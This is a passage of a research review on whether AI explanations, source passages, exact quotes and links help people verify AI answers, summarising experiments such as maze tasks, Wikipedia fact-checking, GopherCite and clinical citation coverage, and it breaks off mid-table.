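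An AI whose answers people can verify can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that classifies only 10% correctly, but whose explanations always let the person tell whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the other images alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

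Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer depends on the task as well as the format. People can verify the answer to a factual question from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, because the sentence states the answer. But highlighted words in a review aren't enough to confirm that the review is positive, since the rest may be negative.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and credit explanations with complementary performance in only five: two on factual questions, one on mazes, and two in which people could question a language model. Most of the others used explanations that indicate how much each part of the input influenced the AI. This fits their argument, but they already knew the results when they sorted the studies, and they had no separate measure of how verifiable each explanation was.

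They acknowledge that explanations don't always let people verify an answer. If the path an AI draws through a maze crosses a wall, that path is invalid, but the AI's answer could still be right because another path might exist. A person who notices a bad reason for a right answer may reject the answer, and even someone who doesn't must solve the problem from scratch. If the AI gives a credible reason for a wrong answer, there is no obvious flaw to catch. And when an outcome depends partly on chance, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation can fully verify a prediction.

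The checker also needs some knowledge of the task, as the exam-problem results suggested. Fok and Weld cite research on group puzzle-solving, where one member with the right answer can persuade the others if they know enough to recognise a solution.

Small changes to a question can remove the benefit of an explanation. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, a path drawn to one exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this. But the reader would still have to trust that no shorter paths exist, and checking that may be as hard as answering the original question.

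### The cost of checking

A review of finished studies can't show that verifiability caused their results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) directly varied how much effort checking took. They propose that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if checking it takes much less work than solving the problem.

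They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, picked one. Its explanation traced a valid path when it was right and a path that went through a wall when it was wrong. A wall crossing therefore proved the answer wrong, but the work needed to find one varied.

In the first study, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw its path highlighted. On large mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, the highlighting reduced overreliance on the AI. It made no notable difference to overreliance on small mazes or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, on medium ones. In an unplanned analysis, the highlighting also raised overall accuracy on large mazes, so people had not just become more suspicious of every answer.

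In the second study, another 170 people read the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). On medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The two versions contain the same information, but a person has to trace the written directions onto the maze one step at a time.

In a small exploratory study with large mazes, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, to make errors as obvious as possible. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only three, so the result rests on about 45 decisions. It is also hard to apply to real systems, because software that could detect its own error this way could withhold the answer instead of leaving a person to catch it.

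People also accepted fewer wrong AI answers when each maze they solved correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for solving one with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why Bansal and colleagues' explanations did not reduce overreliance. They suggest that judging a review may have been too easy for highlighting to save any effort, while the LSAT arguments may have been too hard to follow. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos adds that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task itself. In the maze studies, errors were easy to see because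 the line crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Errors in an argument about a contract are seldom as easy to see.

### Two kinds of difficulty

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite of the maze result, that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw the words that counted most for and against its suggestion highlighted.

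The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. On the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlighting were less likely to agree with a wrong suggestion. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased and seemed to reverse for the hardest biographies (*p* = 0.039 for the change with difficulty).

The two experiments make their tasks hard in different ways. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but it still has one clear solution, and the highlighted path removes most of the effort. A hard biography takes no more work to read than an easy one, but several professions fit it. Highlighted words indicate what influenced the AI, which mainly helps readers who already know the answer and can see that the AI relied on the wrong words. Zhang and colleagues interpret their result in much the same way and consider it consistent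 with Fok and Weld's argument.

Their evidence is modest. Highlighting improved accuracy more on easy biographies than on hard ones, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.118). They also analysed only the AI's wrong suggestions. If people who saw the highlighting also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions, it may have made them more likely to reject suggestions in general, not better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

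### Visual puzzles and law school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the current version of their visual puzzle paper, compares two tasks on which explanations had very different effects. One used the same type of puzzle as their three-stage experiment, where explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. The other used LSAT questions. Each group had only 20 people, and each person answered ten questions, six of which the AI got right.

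In the table below, a correction means the person rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one. The 57% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Task and support | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected AI when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
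| LSAT, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT, people who saw the language model's explanations agreed with more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than people who saw only its answers. Greater willingness to accept the AI's answers can't explain this, because it would have led to fewer corrections. The group that saw explanations was also the only one to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, although it failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

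On the visual puzzles, accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no form of support did significantly better than the answer alone. The test for differences in corrections across all four forms of support fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055), although the gap between explanations and probabilities looks large. That comparison also involves two models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and DCNet, which chose among the eight options directly from the images, supplied the probabilities. The researchers selected puzzles separately for each condition so that the AI was right on six out of ten in each, and the errors in one set may have been easier to spot.

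Cohen and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in an earlier version of the paper, describing a "persuasion paradox" in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their performance, and sometimes make it worse. In the current version, they emphasise that the differences between forms of support on the visual puzzles were not significant, and conclude that the best form depends on the task.

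The earlier version also recommended accepting the AI's answer when its top two probabilities differed by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeping the person's answer. This policy scored 69.5% on the visual puzzles. The current version uses the policy only as a benchmark, because the score was calculated from the answers of the 20 people who had seen the probabilities. Those people scored 60.5%, so they seem not to have fully used the evidence in the probabilities. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to its chosen answer whether or not it was right. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, which may be why the probabilities didn't help there.

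Explanations may have helped on only one of the tasks because they were easier to check there. A reader can compare a sentence about an LSAT argument directly with the argument, but must turn a sentence about a visual pattern back into shapes and positions before using it, as people in the maze study had to trace written directions onto the maze. Cohen and colleagues offered a similar reason in the earlier version.

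However, the explanations also differed in content. On the visual puzzles, the researchers asked the model for reasons for one choice. On the LSAT, they asked for a sentence or two about every option, which is closer to a two-sided explanation. Readers therefore saw something about the right option even when the AI chose wrongly. The expert explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, were also short and in plain language, but they argued only for the AI's choice, and accuracy with them was 17 points lower. Covering every option may therefore have mattered more than the task did. But the two tasks also used different models and numbers of options, so this experiment can't separate the possible causes.

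The evidence on LSAT corrections is also weaker than it looks. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. The 20-point gain in corrections is about the same size as the gap on the visual puzzles, which was not statistically significant, so the gain may not be significant either. The 24-point gain in accuracy is more reliable because follow-up comparisons between the groups support it.

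### Right answers with wrong explanations

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI gives a right answer for a bad reason. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, with help from an AI whose answers were always right. Some participants also saw a correct explanation written by GPT-4o. Others saw an incorrect one, which mentioned features visible in the photograph but didn't properly justify the AI's answer. Participants could open a description of the three styles at any time. Afterwards, they classified more buildings without AI.

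| Support during the main task | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI answer alone | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Because the AI was always right in this experiment, every disagreement with it was a wrong rejection. People wrongly rejected 7.5% of answers with correct explanations and 14% with incorrect ones, a significant difference (*p* = 0.021). Incorrect explanations did not lead to significantly more wrong rejections than showing the answer alone. Rejecting an answer because its explanation is bad can be sensible if bad explanations usually accompany wrong answers. The experiment included no wrong answers, so it can't show how often this would help.

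Spitzer and colleagues also tested whether incorrect explanations do lasting harm. They write in their abstract that these explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later, but their results are weaker than that. In the final test, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored nine points below those who had seen correct ones, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.085). The group shown incorrect explanations did describe the three styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the AI's answers. Even so, they classified buildings 11 points more accurately than before they used the AI, while people who never had AI support got slightly worse.

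## Experiments comparing explanations with source passages

When an AI answers from documents, a person checking the answer can read the AI's explanation or the documents themselves. The explanation is shorter and usually includes a verdict, but it may omit or misstate something in the documents. Several teams have compared the two by giving some checkers an explanation and others the source text.

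### ChatGPT's explanations and ten Wikipedia passages

The most direct comparison is still by Si and colleagues, who generated their explanations with GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The group shown one-sided explanations and the group shown passages were about equally accurate overall, but they made errors on different claims. The table shows the share of correct judgements, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict on the claim was right.

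| What the checker saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were probably harder, since even people with no help did worse on them. Overreliance therefore accounts for only part of the fall from 87% to 35%. But on those claims, people with an explanation did 14 percentage points worse than people with no help and 19 points worse than people with the passages.

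When ChatGPT was right, people who read its explanation were 8 points more accurate than people who read the passages. When it was wrong, they were 19 points less accurate. By the break-even formula, the two groups would be equally accurate if ChatGPT were right on 19/27 of the claims, or about 70%. It was right on 78%, so explanations came out slightly ahead. If following a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point rises to about 88%. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people. The standard error is about 5 points for the 8-point gain and about 8 or 9 points for the 19-point loss.

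People also checked claims much faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 with passages. At those speeds, someone working for an hour would judge about 44 claims correctly with explanations and 17 with passages.

However, the passages group can't have read everything. Ten passages of 188 words each come to nearly 1,900 words, and reading them all in two and a half minutes would require a speed of about 750 words a minute. The screen showed only the first passage in full until the participant clicked on others, and it highlighted words that appeared in the claim, so people probably skimmed. A careful reader might have done better than 54% on the hard claims but would have taken longer.

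#### How people caught the wrong explanations

Si and colleagues asked participants how they had made each judgement. Among people who saw only an explanation, the most common reason for rejecting a wrong one was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then wrote that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in the Bronx, a contradiction that readers could notice without knowing anything about Hughes.

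This is a worrying way to catch errors because it depends on the AI contradicting itself. If a model misread a source and then argued consistently from the misreading, the reader would have no such clue. Newer models seem likely to contradict themselves less often within a paragraph, so the 35% may be optimistic for the errors they still make.

People also rejected correct explanations, and in 46.4% of those cases they relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One participant remembered touring Alcatraz and accepted a false claim about a music room there.

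#### Two arguments, or an argument with its sources

With a two-sided explanation, accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong rose from 35% to 56%, but accuracy on the claims it got right fell from 87% to 73%. Both changes were significant. Weighted by ChatGPT's actual success rate, the figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with the one-sided explanation or the passages.

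If agreement with ChatGPT's verdict counts as acceptance, *d′* was about 0.74 with the one-sided explanation and 0.76 with the two-sided one. The second argument seems to have made people less inclined to agree with ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was right. The study's design partly explains this, because the two-sided group did not see which side ChatGPT favoured.

In 41.8% of their comments on the two-sided explanations, people said they had chosen the more convincing side. In another 26.9%, they said they had noticed that both sides reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue its assigned side and declared a claim true when the prompt asked for reasons it was false. Readers again benefited from a weakness that a better model might not have. *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly found that people who saw a language model's arguments for both answers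 were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong, but it found no benefit in overall accuracy.

The group that received both the passages and the one-sided explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, about as long as the group with only the passages. They did read the passages, and when they caught a wrong explanation, they gave the passages as their reason 63.5% of the time. But they caught fewer errors than the passages-only group (43% against 54%), though that gap could easily be chance. The table's figures imply that they were right about 77% of the time overall, the highest of the five groups, so Si and colleagues may be too harsh in calling the combination redundant. However, their advantage over the passages-only group on claims that ChatGPT got right was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

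### Taking the explanation apart

A one-sided explanation combines evidence, reasoning and a verdict, any of which could mislead people. To separate their effects, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI fact-checker whose output they could show in parts (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users and asked people recruited online whether each was accurate.

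The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people working alone on 75.1%. Jain and colleagues wanted to let the AI handle the sentences it was confident about and send people the rest, so they focused on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only 60.5% of these. Ten groups, averaging 72 people, rated these and some easier sentences. One group had no assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output. Everyone could search the web, so the unassisted group was much more likely to find evidence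 than people in the Wikipedia experiment who saw only a claim.

The table shows accuracy on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What the checker saw | Overall | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

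Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it sharply when the AI was wrong. Also showing a confidence score did not fix this problem. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse than the unassisted group, while a verdict alone had no significant effect.

The quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, and they did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. If an AI finds the right page but misjudges it, its quotes may still lead the reader to the right answer. Search results without selected quotes did not help (68.7%), so the benefit seems to have come from the AI's ability to pick out the relevant lines.

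One group saw two complete outputs with evidence, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This two-sided explanation left people no better off than having no assistant (64.9%). It was twice as long as any other display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, so people may have stopped reading.

#### The effect of practice

Two things weaken the evidence that quotes help. The overall gain (*p* = 0.023) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing nine forms of help with one baseline. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with more practised people from the same pool, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotes no longer made a significant difference. In that round, the full output with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004).

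Practice may also explain most of the two-point gain in the main result. The AI rated the sentences it was confident about, and the majority vote of several people settled the rest. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 89.3% when those people worked unassisted and 91.3% when they had quotes. But the unassisted ratings came from the first round, while the people with quotes could have taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, where both groups came from the practised pool, accuracy was 90.3% without quotes and 90.5% with them.

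Paying people a bonus for accurate work, equal to their hourly rate, did not reduce their overreliance on the full output. Larger payments did reduce overreliance in the maze studies, where errors were easier to see.

### A whole article, three paragraphs or an explanation

In these two experiments, the AI gave verdicts on claims. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, studied a more ordinary task, checking facts that an AI has extracted from a document. They gave 162 people tables of answers about three news articles on threatened animals, covering details such as the study's location, the technology used and the main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one answer placed a study of the capercaillie, a grouse that lives in Scotland, in Alberta, Canada.

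One group checked the answers against the whole article. A second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most distinctive words with the answer, and a third saw an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Each group had 54 people. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| What the checker saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
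|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant (*p* = 0.08), but people with an explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with the three paragraphs. They were just as confident in their judgements and trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, although they didn't trust the explanation more than other people trusted the article or the paragraphs.

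Two design details affect that 60%. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify every answer, but for some wrong answers it explained why they were wrong, and these texts were left in. Explanations that always defended the answer might have misled more people. On the other hand, the instructions described the explanation as the work of a different AI that would check whether the answer was correct. That gave people a reason to defer to it, and they had no article to compare it with.

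The wrong answers were also artificial, because a model made them up on request. A detail that appears nowhere in an article is easier to reject than a real finding that the AI slightly distorted.

### Three similar break-even points

These three experiments used different models and tasks but found similar patterns in when an explanation is better than passages. To make the results comparable, the table counts agreement with the AI's verdict as acceptance, even where the people reading passages did not see that verdict. For the DeepMind experiment, "explanation" means the output that included reasoning, verdicts and the quotes, but no confidence score.

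| Experiment | Right answers accepted: explanation / passages | Wrong answers accepted: explanation / passages | *d′*: explanation / passages | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 87% / 79% | 65% / 46% | 0.74 / 0.91 | 70% |
| Jain and colleagues | 86% / 79% | 55% / 36% | 0.95 / 1.18 | 74% |
| Irons and colleagues | 98% / 84% | 60% / 19% | 1.83 / 1.87 | 74% |

In all three experiments, people were slightly better at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones when they saw source passages instead of explanations, though each difference is small enough to be chance. The larger effect was that people in every experiment were more willing to accept an answer, correct or not, when they saw an explanation.

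Many AI systems now exceed 74% accuracy on questions that a document can answer, so by this calculation people would usually judge more answers correctly with explanations than with passages. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the CSIRO experiment, they would judge about 92% of answers correctly with explanations and 84% with the three paragraphs. Accepting every answer without checking would do almost as well as using explanations, at 90%.

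If ten out of 100 answers were wrong, people with explanations would accept about six of the errors, and people with source paragraphs about two. But the people with paragraphs would also reject about 14 correct answers. That may be worthwhile if someone then looks up the rejected answers properly, but probably isn't if they are discarded. The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way as the AI becomes more accurate, when they might well become less vigilant.

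### When people have both

Most current products offer both an explanation and its source, showing an answer and letting readers open the documents behind it. Whether this keeps readers from being misled seems to depend on whether they open those documents.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. The verdicts, half of them wrong, came from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model. One group saw only this material, a second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third also saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Nearly all of them looked at the evidence documents.

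People said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of decisions, more than any other source of information. The AI's explanation was second at 51.8%, but that average includes the group whose explanation only restated the verdict and certainty. Only three people opened no evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

The explanations made almost no difference to reliance. People given an explanation of the verdict used 76% of the right verdicts and 39% of the wrong ones. Those given an explanation of certainty used 71% and 32%, and those given no explanation used 73% and 36%. *d′* was about 1.0 in all three groups. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations based on quoted evidence may be less misleading than free-standing summaries, because readers can see where the explanation doesn't match the evidence.

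That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. People's reports of what they used are also a poor guide to what improved their judgements, as the ratings of the fat-content explanations showed. In the group with no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, which gives some reason for caution even though it did no visible harm when there were only two documents to read.

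Results are worse when sources are less convenient to use. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people questions about short news and history videos. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also question an assistant built on Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than those in the experiments above. For part of the group with the assistant, it answered accurately for two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the last.

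People without an AI assistant watched the relevant part of the video before giving 75% of their answers. People with an assistant used it for 42% of their answers without ever watching that part. In the round with false AI answers, participants who hadn't watched it were right only about 20% of the time, while those who had watched it came within 10 percentage points of the accuracy of people without AI. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. Because participants chose whether to watch, some of the accuracy gap may reflect how careful they generally were.

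Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, found the same problem in web search. Participants looked up whether a medical treatment works, using either search results alone or similar results with an AI overview on top. The researchers had told the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer the question wrongly. Participants were right 65.9% of the time with the results alone and 43.2% of the time with the wrong overview. The share who opened at least one result fell from 85% to 64%.

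So an AI answer can make a source less useful by making it seem unnecessary. Neither experiment included an AI answer without a source, so they don't show how much the source helped. But they suggest that the passages in the earlier experiments helped partly because those participants had little else to rely on. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who seemed not to have opened the supporting text, so their error rates cover only people who appeared to open it.

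### Missing evidence and missing sources

Passages can help only if they contain the evidence. In the Wikipedia experiment, the ten passages included every sentence needed to settle the claim 81.5% of the time. When any of those sentences was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people with the passages also did much worse. An explanation written from the same passages can't supply the missing evidence, and it may give a verdict anyway, which makes the gap harder to notice.

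The three paragraphs in the CSIRO experiment had a similar weakness. People given the paragraphs rejected about 16% of right answers, compared with 9% for people given the whole article. They may have treated missing support as a sign of error, which helps catch made-up answers but leads people to reject right ones when the search has missed the evidence. In an exploratory analysis, the type of support people were given made no difference to their accuracy on short answers such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article did significantly better than those with an explanation and somewhat better than those with the paragraphs (*p* = 0.08). Checking a summary may require evidence from throughout a document, and three paragraphs can easily leave some of it out.

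Sources can also mislead on their own. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, search snippets saying only that a treatment works were twice as common as snippets saying only that it doesn't. Across all conditions, 89% of people correctly answered that melatonin helps with jet lag, but only 33% correctly answered that traction does not help with lower back pain. A checker who faithfully follows one-sided sources will make the same mistakes as an AI that follows them.

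Explanations may not always save time, either. People worked faster with explanations than with passages in the experiments on Wikipedia claims and news articles. But in the DeepMind experiment, every form of assistance made people slower than working alone, and plain search results slowed them the most. Those people could already search the web as briefly as they liked, and the assistant's output gave them more to read.

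People could look up the answers to all the questions in these experiments. Crowdworkers had written the claims in the Wikipedia experiment from Wikipedia itself, and Irons and colleagues kept only the types of question that all three of their articles answered. No source passage states whether an integral, a piece of new code or a business plan is right. A checker can look up a formula or a price but must still judge whether the steps follow, and the AI's reasoning may be the only text available for judging that.

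## Answers that come with quotes and citations

When a document states the answer, an AI can quote the relevant sentence so the checker doesn't have to read most of the document. In Jain and colleagues' first round of testing, selected quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved checkers' accuracy. But a quote can support an answer less than it appears to, and a link gives readers no evidence unless they open it.

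### How GopherCite quotes its sources

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, one of the first systems of this kind, built on DeepMind's language model Gopher. GopherCite writes a claim, the title of a web page and a quote from that page as a single string of text, with fixed symbols between the parts so that software can display them separately. In an answer about Scooby-Doo, for example, it gives the claim "A Great Dane dog", the title of the page about the series, and a sentence from that page that mentions the "talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

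GopherCite sends the question to Google Search and collects the top results. The language model reads one page at a time and writes a candidate answer with a quote, cycling through the pages until it has up to 64 candidates. Another model scores the candidates, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This scoring model learned from about 33,000 human comparisons to predict which of two quoted answers people would prefer. If the best score falls below a set threshold, GopherCite can reply "I don't know" instead.

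Language models can easily misquote. After brief training, Gopher copied its quotes exactly only about 75% of the time. Menick and colleagues therefore restricted the model's quotes to exact text from the source.

The model writes the claim before the quote, and Menick and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ensures the quoted passage is the reason the model made that claim.

The researchers had people rate the answers in two ways. An answer was "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply. It was "supported" if the quote alone convinced the rater that the whole answer was true. One answer explained that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does. An article said exactly that, so the answer was supported, but it wasn't a plausible reply to the question of why. Another answer gave a precise date for an event in a poem but quoted lines that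 contained no date, so it was plausible but not supported.

Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to 115 short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to 121 questions that needed an explanation. Answers and evidence chosen by people scored 83.5% on the factual questions. When GopherCite declined the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its scores on the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for those that needed an explanation.

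These figures measure the quality of the answers rather than how accurately the raters judged them. No group judged the same answers without quotes, so the experiment doesn't test whether quotes helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Declining to answer could help a checker in another way, by removing some wrong answers before the checker sees them.

### What a quote can establish

For a quote to show that a claim is true, the quoted words must appear in the source and support the whole claim. The source must also be right, and the AI must not have left out contrary evidence. Software can confirm the wording, and a reader can judge the support by comparing two short pieces of text. Neither check shows whether the source is right or whether the AI left out contrary evidence.

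The gap appears in GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and other false answers. Raters who saw the quotes found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. In a separate evaluation, raters saw the same answers without quotes, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, and found only 22.2% both true and informative. So at least 37% of all the answers were plausible and supported but not both true and informative, which is more than 60% of the answers that passed the first evaluation.

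When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an encyclopedia page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotes are genuine and both pages are accurate, but they describe a slogan and a novel, so they aren't evidence about real drinks or firemen.

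Menick and colleagues point out that having to quote a source puts a system at a disadvantage on such questions. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a search finds only the slogan. But many articles debunk the belief that people use only 10% of their brains, and GopherCite quoted one to answer that question correctly. Some true claims can't be supported by a short quote. To support the claim that no US president was an AI researcher, a system would have to list every president's occupations.

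Most readers would notice the mistake about Red Bull. They would be less likely to notice that a quote came from a medical study that several later studies had failed to replicate, another case the researchers raise. GopherCite's training did little to discourage such selective quoting, because the scoring model was given only the quote, not the rest of the page. The researchers suggest having a second AI look for quotes that count against the claim, as an opposing debater would.

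### How much of a claim the quotes cover

By September 2026, most leading models could quote accurately without GopherCite's restrictions, but their quotes often supported only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to follow every clinical claim with an exact quote. A program checked the wording of the quotes, and an AI judge decided whether the quotes alone supported every point of the claim. The judge agreed closely with two of the researchers, who each labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts.

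The table shows results for six of the models as shares of all the claims each one made. The last column also counts claims that the judge could fully support with other text from the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has an exact quote | Quotes support the whole claim | Quotes or other text support the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
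| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Across all the models, only two of about 7,000 quoted claims had quotes that contradicted them. When a quote didn't fully support a claim, it was usually because the claim contained a detail that the quote lacked. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. Its quote included the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. A clinician would have to open the guideline to confirm the timing.

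Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and long sentences need more support, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues explicitly told them to quote support for every point, but a gap remained. The scoring was also strict, because each quote counted only towards the claim sentence just before it.

An incomplete quote is therefore weak evidence that a claim is wrong. About three quarters of the claims that Claude Opus 5's quotes did not fully support were fully supported elsewhere in the text it had read. A checker who rejected every claim with an incomplete quote would reject many sound ones, as people given three paragraphs did in the CSIRO experiment. But a checker who grew used to incomplete quotes might stop noticing the claims that had no support anywhere. Even a fully supported claim can be wrong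 because, as the researchers note, a guideline can be out of date.

Quotes make checking faster. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, timed 31 crowdworkers as they decided whether citations supported the sentences in an answer. The workers were fastest when the answer consisted mostly of direct quotes. They took over 40% longer when a model had paraphrased the quotes, and about three times as long when GPT-4 had answered freely and a separate tool had added citations afterwards. These timings don't measure how often the workers decided correctly.

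The workers also found answers made of quotes less useful. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted version listed facts about each film and director, but the reader had to work out that one director was Argentine and the other British. A freer version began with "No". That conclusion isn't in any of the quotes, so a checker has to test the reasoning as well as the sources.

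### Answers with links

Many products give a link instead of a quote, which leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared how such links and explanations affect people's decisions. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered each question first and was right half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

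The table counts agreement with Theta as acceptance, and *d′* is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
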